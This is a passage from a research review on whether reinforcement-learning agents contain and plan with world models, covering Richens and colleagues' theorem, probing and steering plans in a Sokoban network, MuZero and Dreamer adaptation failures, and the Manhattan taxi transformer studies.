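The same paper shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The agent can choose between having a move succeed r times in a row and having it fail m times in a row. If the move succeeds with probability p, the agent's first action shows whether p^r or (1 − p)^m is larger, and varying r and m narrows down p. The number of goals needed per transition grows only in proportion to n, and the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the general bound.

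### Containing a model without planning

An agent can contain a recoverable model without planning with it, and Cifuentes's proof makes it easy to construct such an agent. Suppose an agent has a table that lists the best first action for each of these simple goals, and it moves at random after that. It is optimal for every goal the proof uses, so an experimenter can recover accurate transition probabilities from it. It also has a world model in the strict sense used here, because the information in its table can be used to predict the results of its actions, but it never makes those predictions.

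Richens and colleagues accept this limit, writing that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The conference proceedings list their paper as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), while another version has "contain" instead of "need". "Contain" is closer to what they prove, because the agent with the table needs only the right answers, and an observer with enough time can work out the dynamics from them.

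The table is a less plausible explanation for an agent that succeeds at every goal up to some depth. Even in the ring of eight squares, there are more than 2^(2^64) goals of depth two, far too many for any physical table to store. A real agent that could handle them all would have to compute its actions from something much more compact. Planning with a model is an obvious way to do this, and I would count such broad success as good evidence for it. But this argument is about storage, and neither theorem shows that the agent must compute its actions by predicting and comparing possible futures.

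The experiment in the 2025 paper doesn't help settle the question, because its agents were model-based. Each learned a model from random moves in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then used it to plan how to reach its goals. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 moves to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the method can work even when the theorem's conditions don't hold, but applying it to a model-free agent that accepts many goals would have been more informative.

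### Older theorems and objections to them

Earlier attempts to prove that capable agents have models met with serious objections. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Critics, including John Wentworth, have pointed out that it shows only that, under certain conditions, the best regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, and that response could be the same for every state. By that standard, a thermostat stuck on "off" could count as a model of the house. Richens and colleagues agree with the criticism but say their own theorem avoids it, because their procedure recovers numbers that can be used to predict what the environment will do.

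A related objection concerns representation theorems, such as the one Leonard Savage published in the 1950s. These show that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, it behaves as if it were maximising some utility given some set of beliefs. But an observer may be able to fit beliefs and a utility even to an agent that acts at random, so such a fit doesn't show that the agent has learned anything about the world. Richens and colleagues reply that they assume competence instead of rational preferences, and that they recover the true dynamics instead of beliefs that merely fit the behaviour. This is a good answer to the objection about learning, but it doesn't address the one about planning, since the agent with the table is competent too.

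In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations. Richens and colleagues conclude the opposite from their theorem, that there is no "model-free" route to general agents. The theorem shows that agents meeting its conditions must carry information about the environment's dynamics, but it doesn't require them to have a separate component for prediction. In this report, "model-free" means only that an agent lacks such a component, so the theorem doesn't rule out general agents that are model-free in this sense.

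### Looking for an outdated model

The recovery procedure might still be useful after a rule change. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that acts almost optimally according to its own model, which may be wrong. In that case, the procedure recovers the agent's model rather than the true dynamics. Suppose the ice gets worse, so that moving right succeeds only 30% of the time, and the agent starts to fail. The experimenter could give it the goals about ten attempts again. If it still switched at k = 7, it would be relying on the old probability of 0.7, and a stale model would explain its failure better than the lack of a model.

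This would work only with an agent that accepts such goals. It also assumes that the agent acts on some kind of model, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't prove that the agent has one. A table of answers from before the change would also switch at k = 7.

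## The view that behaviour cannot decide: reading an agent's plan while its world changes

The recovery procedure can't distinguish a planner with an outdated model from a table of old answers, and other tests have the same problem. In the two-step task, some habits produce nearly the same choices as planning, and Sutton's Dyna agent misses a shortcut just as an agent with no model might.

Supporters of the third view conclude that even a carefully designed rule change cannot settle the question by itself, because any limited set of choices could come from a planner or from stored responses that happen to match. But researchers who can look inside the agent have another source of evidence. Suppose a wall appears ten squares ahead, across the agent's route. The agent's next few moves may be the same whether or not the wall has affected its plans. If its network holds a plan that researchers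 can read, the plan should change well before the behaviour does.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports structured, planning-like behaviour in model-free agents without explicit world models, and recommends studying such agents as researchers study animals, by looking at behaviour and neural activity together. Bush and colleagues did something close to this with their Sokoban agent, and in a few levels they changed the board while reading the agent's plan.

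### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid with walls. Moving into a box pushes it one square. If a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board that holds 32 numbers for every square. Information passes mainly between neighbouring squares. The network updates its layers three times before each move, in steps called ticks, and its memory carries over to the next move. Bush and colleagues trained the agent for 250 million steps on 900,000 levels, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels of the same kind. The training did not require it to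 predict the next state of the board.

DRC agents solve more of the difficult levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first. A planner could use the extra time to search further, but complicated rules of thumb might benefit from it too. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the network for evidence that it met their three conditions for planning: it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. These conditions concern planning at the time of decision, so Dyna would not meet them.

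### Reading the plan

The researchers guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, as a map. For each square, they asked two questions: in which direction will the agent next step onto it, and in which direction will a box next leave it? Each question has five possible answers (up, down, left, right or never), and the correct one depends on what the agent does in the rest of the episode.

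They then trained probes to read the answers from the network's memory. If g is the list of 32 numbers for a square, the probe computes a score for each answer k,

score(k) = w(k) · g

and picks the highest. The weights w(k) are all that the probe learns, 160 numbers in total. A probe this small can't work out a route for itself, so if it succeeds, the network must already have done most of the work.

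The answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. The researchers therefore used F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and misses and reach 1 for a perfect probe. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the five answers. The last column is for probes given only the contents of the square.

| What the probe predicts | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Board only |
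|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

Giving the comparison probes the eight surrounding squares as well raised their scores to only 0.46 and 0.52. Therefore, the network's memory for a single square contains information about the future that isn't visible anywhere near that square.

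Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores a list of the actions it will take one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on. Much larger probes for these actions did only slightly better than probes given only the board, so the plan seems to be a map of routes rather than a list of moves.

### Watching the plan form

Together, the answers for all the squares form a picture of arrows running from boxes to targets. The researchers drew this picture after successive ticks and found that routes, often several at once, grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met.

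Some of the routes changed in ways that suggest the agent was evaluating them. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a short corridor to a target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and target. A few ticks later, the plan showed a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the plan at first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them.

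These are selected examples from levels that the researchers designed by hand, five for each pattern. They also ran larger tests. In one, they held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, and the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of what it went on to do. In another, they used levels where pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor with another box and target at its far end. If the plan grows backward from the far end, the agent should need more time when the corridor is longer. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no extra steps when the corridor was two squares long, two extra steps when it was ten squares long, and three when it was fourteen.

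### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check whether the decoded plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues wrote a different plan into the network's memory by adding a probe's weights for the answer they wanted:

new g = g + w(k)

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk either a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random weights of similar size.

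| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often in some cases, and their results varied widely, so the box result in the first layer is not very impressive. The other results are hard to explain unless the network acts on what the probes read. The researchers also improved the agent's play on another 200 levels, none of which it could solve without extra time. Writing part of the right plan into the network let it solve some of them.

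### A wall across the planned route

Because the researchers could read the agent's plan, they could see how changing the board affected it. In five handcrafted levels, they let the agent take one step, then added a wall on the route along which it was planning to push a box. They kept the network's weights fixed and decoded the planned pushes after each of the first six steps.

In all five levels, a new route replaced the blocked one within the steps shown. In one level, the plan had been to push the central box straight down to its target. After the wall appeared, the arrows led left, down and then right around it. In another, the new route went right, down, left and up into the target.

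We would hope to see this from a planner, but the evidence is five sets of pictures. Bush and colleagues don't say how often plans change like this across a larger set of levels, how many steps the change usually takes, or how another kind of agent would compare.

Bush and colleagues also removed a wall to open a shorter route. The plan switched to the new route in three of five levels and stayed the same in the other two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching. Dyna misses its shortcut because it lacks information, but the Sokoban agent receives the whole board at every step, so in those two levels its network had the information and did not use it to improve the plan. Someone watching only the agent's moves could not easily tell which of these two causes was responsible.

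Two of the paper's other tests also used boards unlike those in training. In one, the boards had five or six boxes and as many targets, instead of four, and the network still drew routes connecting them. In the other, the researchers removed the agent from five levels. The network still drew routes in all five, but in some levels without an agent the plan later faded for reasons the researchers could not explain.

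The added wall is a small change. Walls stood in different places in the training levels, and the agent always sees where they are, so by the definitions used here this is a layout change in the middle of an episode. The only new thing was that a wall appeared during play, when the network already had a plan in memory. The test shows that the plan responds to the current board, but not that the network can learn a new rule. A network could respond to the board by working out its routes again at every step.

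### A forecast or a plan?

The probes learned to predict what the agent went on to do, so they read forecasts of its behaviour, which aren't necessarily plans. If an agent always followed walls clockwise, a probe might find its future path in the network even though the agent had never considered another one. The interventions show that the decoded routes influence behaviour, but a stored instruction would do that too. The levels without an agent help distinguish plans from forecasts, because the network still connected boxes to targets when there was no future behaviour to forecast. But the claim that the network evaluates alternatives rests largely on pictures of changing plans.

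Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, treat these as separate questions. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They trained their own DRC agent and tested it on hard levels from a standard collection instead of handcrafted ones. Their probe for box pushes had an F1 score of 0.86 and correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. Changing the network activity that this probe read redirected the box in 49% of cases, or 83% when they counted a success in any of the three other directions, leaving out those that would obviously ruin the level. Doing the same with the probe for the agent's own steps redirected the agent much less often, in 7% and 21% of cases by the same two measures.

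They took this as strong evidence of a plan that controls behaviour. But they found no sign that the network assigned a value to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search.

Their study also explains why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which lowers its reward and looks like a mistake. An earlier post, *Pacing Outside the Box*, suggested from behaviour alone that this pacing gives the network more time to compute. The probes support that explanation. Plans were worse when a circle began (F1 score 0.51) than at similar moments in other episodes (0.68), and they then improved about 60% faster per step. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

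### How the network draws a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced how this network builds its plans and found that they could read the plans without probes. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. In a channel for "right", strong activity on a square means that a box there will later move right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, which helps to explain why writing directly to the channels that hold the plan steered the agent more reliably.

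Fixed connections between neighbouring squares extend the routes. In a "right" channel, they pass activity to the next square on the right, where a pushed box would land. Other connections extend routes backward from the targets. Where a route runs into a wall, the activity becomes negative. The negative values spread back along the route and erase it, which lets an alternative route replace it.

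To test this, the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive. In one level, the network's planned route then went through the wall. In a larger test with positions from 512 levels, the same change kept the adjoining part of the route from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant parts of the plan, and in 48.9% for channels that hold the next few moves. This mechanism probably explains why the routes changed in the added-wall test, although Bush and colleagues used a separately trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four more networks of this design.

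An agent not built to predict anything therefore has at least part of a world model, because its weights contain information about where a pushed box goes and what stops it. The theorems of Richens and colleagues show how to infer such information from an agent's choices, whereas here researchers located it in the weights and changed its effects.

The network also compares alternatives, though rather crudely. When two routes compete for the same box, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. Strength depends mainly on which route connects the box and target first, rather than on how much reward each would bring. When the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. They nevertheless conclude that the network is a learned optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues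 described. They reached this stronger conclusion than the one from 2024 by studying the mechanism more closely, since the agent's behaviour was the same.

Knowing the mechanism can also help explain a failure. If the part that selects moves is replaced, the network can play on boards larger than those in training, and it solves simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares. It fails at 16 by 16, however much time it is given, because the activity that represents its plan fades as routes grow longer, much like the planning signal in the simulated rats of Martinet and colleagues. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 enabled the network to solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25, so the earlier failure did not mean that it had never learned a general rule.

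### The risk of looking for the wrong thing

This kind of evidence is easiest to get when the network's memory has the same shape as the board. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary signs of planning in a more ordinary network without recurrent memory, and in a small version of Pac-Man. For Breakout, they suggest probing for the bricks that the agent will remove with its next ten hits and checking whether a planned tunnel appears. That would be a useful addition to the ToyBox experiments, in which the agents did not aim for a nearly finished tunnel.

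But the researcher has to guess what to probe for. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it planned, without showing them the published results. On average, the teams rediscovered 8.33 of 11 findings from the original study, which Chung had also worked on, but they missed that routes grow from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings, apparently because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on. A search may therefore miss an agent's plan because the researcher probed for the wrong things.

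### If boxes could be pulled

A true rule change in Sokoban would alter what a move does. For example, a box might follow the agent whenever the agent stepped directly away from it. Pushing would work as before, but a box in a corner would no longer be stuck, and an agent that pushed a box onto a target and then stepped straight back would drag the box off again. The board would look normal, so the network could detect the change only from the results of its moves. None of these Sokoban papers reports such a test.

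The network would probably fail the test. Its rule for how boxes move is stored in fixed weights, and nothing in training required it to revise that rule. It would likely keep planning routes that work only by pushing. Each time a box slid off its target, the network would replan from the box's new position and make the same mistake. Its behaviour could look like that of an agent with no model, but the decoded routes would show that it had a model that was out of date. If the network did adapt, perhaps by using its memory of recent moves, its plans should start to include routes out of corners, including corners from which it had never pulled a box. The researchers would first have to check that their probes, which were trained on pushes, could also detect a planned pull.

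Reversing the controls would test a different part of the network. The routes for the boxes would still be correct, and the error would come from the last stage, which turns the plan into a move. If the decoded routes stayed sensible while the agent walked the wrong way, its failure would have little to do with whether it could plan.

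## Agents that plan and still fail

An agent with a sensible plan can also walk the wrong way in a world small enough to work through by hand. Working through such a case makes it easy to see how little we can learn from a failure about what is inside the agent.

### A corridor with swapped controls

A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent starts in cell 3 and gets a reward for reaching cell 5. During training, "right" adds one to its position, "left" subtracts one, and a move into an end wall leaves it in place. The agent learns to press "right" twice. The experimenter then swaps the two controls without telling the agent.

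An agent with the fixed policy "press right in every cell" moves to cell 2, then to cell 1, and then keeps pushing against the wall. A planner with a stale model does the same. In cell 3, its model predicts that "right" leads to cell 4 and "left" to cell 2, so it presses "right". In cell 1, the model predicts that "right" leads to cell 2, so it keeps pressing "right". Nobody could tell the two agents apart by watching them, although the planner predicts and compares the results of its moves before every step.

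If the planner may correct its model, the result depends on how it stores what it knows. Suppose it stores a single rule in which "right" changes the position by d and "left" changes it by −d. Training has set d to +1. The first move after the swap takes the agent from cell 3 to cell 2. From this one observation, it changes d to −1, then presses "left" three times and reaches the goal.

Now suppose the planner keeps a separate entry for each move in each cell and overwrites it with the latest result. After the first move, its entry for "right" in cell 3 leads to cell 2, and so does its entry for "left", which hasn't been corrected yet. The model now has no move from cell 3 to cell 4, so the planner finds no route to the goal and rates every move as equally worthless. The agent's next move depends on how it breaks ties.

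| Agent | Cells visited after the swap |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, … |
| Planner with a stale model | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, … |
| Planner with one shared rule | 3, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Planner with separate entries, ties go to "right" | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, … |
| Planner with separate entries, ties go to "left" | 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5 |

Three of the five agents behave identically, and two of those three are planners. One of these planners updates its model after every move, but it stays in cell 1 because both of its model's entries for that cell now lead back to cell 1. Some exploration, such as an occasional random move or the bonus in Dyna-Q+, would eventually free it.

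The shared rule is not always better. If the experimenter swapped the controls in cell 3 only, the planner with the shared rule would change d to −1 in cell 3, change it back in cell 2, then return to cell 3 and repeat the cycle. It would never reach the goal, because no single value of d is right for the whole corridor. So an agent can plan with a model and keep correcting it, yet still fail because its model cannot represent the change.

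### When only the rewards changed

Agents that do plan with learned models fail too, though many of the best-known examples come from tests that changed the rewards and kept the transition dynamics the same. In every LoCA result below, only the reward changes. It drops from 4 to 1 at one of two end points, and the agent can discover this only near that end point.

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to the Go program AlphaZero, learns a model of its environment and uses it to simulate a tree of possible futures before each move. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart has to get up a hill. An episode ended when the cart reached the top of the hill or was almost at rest at the bottom of the valley. MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2,240 training steps, compared with 7,300 for the model-free learner Sarsa and zero for an ideal planner. Doubling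 the number of simulations from 50 to 100 per move made little difference.

MuZero certainly plans, so this failure must have another cause. van Seijen and colleagues suspect that parts of MuZero assume the agent will keep behaving as it did in training. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* points to a related cause. MuZero looks only a limited number of steps ahead, then relies on stored estimates of how good the resulting situations are, and it updates these estimates only for situations it visits. After the reward change it visits only the area near the hilltop, so its estimates for the rest of the environment still reflect the old reward of 4. Both end points were roughly 80 to 120 steps from where the test began, too far to reach with a search of 50 simulations that each add one step to the tree.

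The same paper tested two other agents with learned models, PlaNet and DreamerV2. PlaNet uses its model to search for a good sequence of actions before it acts. DreamerV2, like Dyna, simulates only between decisions, when it trains a policy on simulated futures, and then follows that policy. Both agents had to move a jointed arm, given as an image, so that its tip rested on one of two targets in opposite corners. Both learned the original task but did not adapt when the reward at one target fell.

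The researchers traced the failure to the replay buffer, the store of past experience that such agents use to train their models. They tried two ways of handling it:

- **Keeping the old experience.** Most of the training data then still came from before the change, and DreamerV2's model continued to overestimate the reward at the changed target.
- **Clearing the buffer at the change.** The model then learned the new reward correctly. But the agent now saw only the area around that target, and its predictions for everywhere else became completely wrong.

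The second problem, called catastrophic forgetting, arises because all of a neural network's predictions share the same weights. The researchers describe the two problems as a dilemma because a large buffer keeps outdated information and a small one loses information that is still correct.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* addresses this by changing which experiences the agent deletes. When a new experience comes in and the buffer already holds enough from the same neighbourhood, the agent deletes the oldest of those instead of the oldest overall. A separate network defines the neighbourhoods by learning early in training which situations are only a move apart. Old rewards near the changed target then disappear quickly, while the agent keeps what it knows about distant places. With this buffer, PlaNet and DreamerV2 both came close to the best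 possible score after the change.

The remedy changed which memories the model trained on, and agents that had seemed unable to adapt then adapted. This is good evidence that they could already use a correct model and had failed because they lacked one.

The paper also shows that the result can depend on when the agent is tested. In a small grid world, an agent with a large ordinary buffer did nearly as well as possible for a while after the change, then got worse as its old experience dropped out of the buffer. A researcher would have called the agent adaptive only if they had tested it early.

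It is less clear how well the remedy would work after a rule change. The network that identifies neighbours is trained once and then stays fixed, but new rules can change which situations are close together. A new wall, for instance, can put two adjacent squares many moves apart. The researchers acknowledge that the agent would then also have to keep relearning its neighbourhoods.

### A model that is accurate only on familiar ground

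Even in an unchanged environment, MuZero's model is reliable for only some of what the agent could do. MuZero trains the model to predict rewards, values and the agent's own choices of action, not what the next screen will look like. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) examined 30 trained agents in each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 in Breakout. They gave the models various sequences of actions and compared the predicted rewards with the real ones. The predictions were less accurate for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

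This matters because of how MuZero searches. At each point in the tree, it simulates the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the estimated value of action a so far, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all actions, and c sets the weight of the second term. π(a) is the probability that MuZero's policy network gives action a before any search. The search therefore rarely tries an action with a low π(a) unless its estimated value is high.

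He and colleagues replaced π(a) with equal probabilities for all actions, so the search could go anywhere. They also had it estimate values by simulating random moves instead of using the value network, so the results depended mostly on the model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, this free search failed completely with the learned model. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with a perfect copy of the environment. The policy network usually hides the model's weaknesses by keeping the search where the model is accurate.

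A rule change could easily remove that protection. If someone reversed the controls, the right move would often be one the agent had rarely made in that situation. MuZero's model would be out of date, and it would probably have been inaccurate for such moves even before the change. The policy network would also steer the search away from them. He and colleagues did not test this, but it follows naturally from their findings, and it makes failure after a rule change rather weak evidence that an agent doesn't plan.

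MuZero's model is useful despite its errors. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero on two board games and three Atari games, with an extra network that turned its internal predictions back into pictures. The pictures became less accurate the further ahead MuZero predicted, especially in the Atari games. In situations typical of early training, which the finished agent no longer encountered, bricks, ghosts and the Pong ball were often blurred or missing. MuZero still played well because planning corrected many of the errors, although very large search trees could make its play worse. An agent can therefore plan successfully with a model that is wrong about many situations, as long as it avoids most of them.

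### When only the dynamics changed

Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023) changed the dynamics in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*. They restricted the moving parts of three simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a cart with a pole, and lifted the restrictions after 500,000 steps. An agent could then score higher, but only if it discovered what it could now do. The old behaviour still worked, as in Sutton's shortcut maze, and DreamerV2 adapted poorly.

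Here too the replay buffer was largely to blame. DreamerV2 picks experiences from its buffer at random, so 10,000 steps after the change only about 2% of what it trains on comes from the new conditions. Kauvar and colleagues instead gave each experience a priority,

p = c · βᵛ + (|L| + ε)ᵅ

where v is how often the agent has already trained on the experience and L is how badly the model predicted it. β lies between 0 and 1, so the first term shrinks each time the agent reuses the experience. The other letters are constants. The agent then trains mostly on what is new or surprising, and DreamerV2 adapted better with this rule.

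They also left an agent, a version of Dreamer rewarded for exploring, alone in an empty arena for 500,000 steps before adding a ball. The agent took ten times as long to touch the ball as one that had found it there from the start, even though the ball was in view for tens of thousands of steps. Animals, by contrast, investigate an object sooner if it is new to a familiar place. The agent's delay does not necessarily show a lack of curiosity, because its model had hardly trained on the ball.

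*JEPA-TTT* is the cleanest experiment of this kind because Zhang and colleagues changed only the dynamics. Their planner did much better when its predictor kept learning than when it was frozen. The predictor works on a compact description of the camera image. Before each decision, the planner uses the predictor to test 256 action sequences and refines the best ones over six rounds. It then carries out the first part of the best sequence and plans again.

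Each of the four tasks had two changes. In one, a robot arm received every command one step late and with its directions mixed up:

(x, y, z) applied now = (y, z, x) commanded one step earlier

In another test, the agent had to push a T-shaped block to a target, and the rule change made the block move at right angles to the push. The table gives the planner's scores before the change, after it with a frozen predictor, and after it with a predictor that kept learning for up to 500 episodes.

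| Task and change | Before | After, frozen | After, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block: commands turned by 90° | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Pushing a block: block moves at 90° to the push | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Two rooms: steering bends with horizontal position | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Two rooms: steering bends across a grid | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Jointed arm: commands turned, first pattern | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
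| Jointed arm: commands turned, second pattern | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Robot arm: directions interfere | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Robot arm: commands delayed and mixed up | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

On average, the frozen planner lost about 60% of its score. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which it ranked a worse plan above a better one because its predictor was wrong about where they would lead. With the updated predictor, the agent ranked the same plans correctly. Updating reduced the error in five-step predictions by 45% to 99%, with an average of 83%. Since the component that scores outcomes stayed fixed and the agent received no rewards during the test, the improvement must have come from better predictions.

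As a check, the researchers also let the predictor keep learning under the original dynamics. The average score rose only from 0.679 to 0.691, so extra practice does not explain most of the recovery. The exception is block pushing, where the planner scored only 0.27 at first and 0.36 after more practice under the old rules. Its scores under the new rules, 0.49 and 0.62, were higher than both, and part of that gain probably came from learning the task properly for the first time.

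The agent scored much higher when it kept what it learned between episodes. In a separate comparison, the predictor either carried its learning over from one episode to the next or returned to its original state each time. It trained equally often in both cases. The average best score was 0.729 with carryover and 0.289 without it, and the lower score is hardly better than with no learning. A test that gave this agent a single episode in the changed world would have found almost no adaptation, even though the agent was planning and correcting its model throughout.

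Zhang and colleagues also let a model-free agent, trained with PPO, keep learning for the same 500 episodes. Although it received the true rewards and the planner did not, its average best score was only 0.307, compared with 0.678 for the planner with the updated predictor. In one of the two-room tests, one of its three runs found the doorway within 50 episodes, another took about 350, and the third never left the first room. Updating a model was the faster way to recover here, but a researcher who saw only the frozen planner's score of 0.267 and the PPO agent's 0.307 would have had no reason to think the planner was the one with a model.

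### The taxi that loses its place

In all these cases, the researchers knew the agent had a model because someone had built one in. It is harder to interpret failures in networks that may have formed a model during training. The most detailed dispute over such a network concerns taxi routes in Manhattan, and it began with an argument based on the network's failures.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on sequences of directions. Each sequence starts with an origin and a destination and continues with turns such as "north" or "southwest". The transformers learned only to predict the next turn and never received the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some trained on shortest routes, some on slightly varied shortest routes, and some on 91 million random walks.

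They all did very well by the usual measures. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, meaning there was a street in that direction, and probes could read the taxi's current intersection from their internal activity in more than 90% of cases. But legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time without using any information about the board.

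They therefore designed stricter tests. If two routes end at the same intersection with the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both, so a network with an accurate map should accept the same ones after each. The random-walk network, the best of the three, scored only 0.50 on this test, where a perfect map would score 1.

Next they had this network produce routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections and tried to draw a street map from those routes. The map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and streets that had to pass over others. To check whether random errors could have caused this, they drew a second map from true routes in which they had altered turns at random, as often as the network made errors. The second map looked much more like Manhattan.

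Finally, they forced the taxi to take detours by replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one, with a fixed probability at each step. The shortest-route network completed 99% of its trips without detours, 69% when detours occurred at 1% of steps, and none when they occurred at half. The random-walk network was far more robust, but it completed only 51% of its trips when, at 75% of steps, it had to take the legal turn it ranked lowest. Vafa and colleagues attributed this fragility to an incoherent internal map.

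These detours override the network's actions but don't change the rules or the street layout, so a map that was accurate before a detour is still accurate after it. An outdated model therefore can't explain the failures, which makes this argument stronger in one respect than the arguments from altered games. However, the detours also send the taxi along routes that hardly ever occurred in training.

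Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activity and came to the opposite conclusion about its map. For each intersection, they averaged the activity over every time the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average to get a characteristic pattern u. They could then locate the taxi by finding the pattern closest to the network's current activity, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

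To find out whether the network uses these patterns, they tried to teleport the taxi. They took a taxi at intersection X, one move from its destination, and edited the network's activity h as if it were at a different intersection T, also one move from the destination but in another direction:

new h = h + 1.5 · u(T) − 1.5 · u(X)

After the edit, the network chose the turn that would have been right from T in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when the edit used patterns from random intersections instead.

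The network also has information about which streets connect the intersections. The researchers put in the pattern for one intersection, gave the network a direction to turn, and checked which pattern grew most. The correct next intersection's pattern grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. Probes did somewhat better, identifying the correct next intersection for 89.2% of moves. The network therefore has an imperfect world model in the sense used here, because it predicts the result of an action.

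When the taxi leaves the road, the network still has its map but no longer represents the taxi's location correctly. The network fits thousands of intersection patterns into a small part of its internal activity, so the patterns overlap. Normally the pattern for the current intersection is the strongest, but it weakens when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination, a combination that is very rare in training. Interference from the other patterns can then make the pattern for the wrong intersection the strongest, and the network picks a turn that would be legal there but may not be legal where the taxi really is.

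Many of these mistakes do no visible harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. A network that confuses two such intersections still makes a legal turn and can often recover its position from its record of where it has just been.

Beckmann and colleagues explain each of the earlier failures this way. A single forced turn was no more disruptive than a turn the network chose itself. But the forced turns were the ones the network ranked lowest, which nearly always lead away from the destination, so a series of them leaves the taxi far from its goal late in the trip. In the test with two routes to the same place, the researchers could read the correct intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed. When they moved the destination further away and left the routes unchanged, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.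 The test therefore measured how hard the rest of the trip was, as well as whether the network knew that the two routes had ended in the same place.

They then tried to repair the failures by strengthening the pattern for the correct intersection after every move. The share of ordinary test trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, since the repair gives the network its position but no new information about streets. But more than a quarter of the detour trips still failed, so losing track of position, or at least the part of that problem this edit can fix, does not explain all the failures.

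Their results also suggest an objection to the check with random errors, in which Vafa and colleagues altered turns independently of one another. A network that mistakes one intersection for another makes a turn that belongs elsewhere on the map, and such errors could easily distort a reconstructed map more than random ones do.

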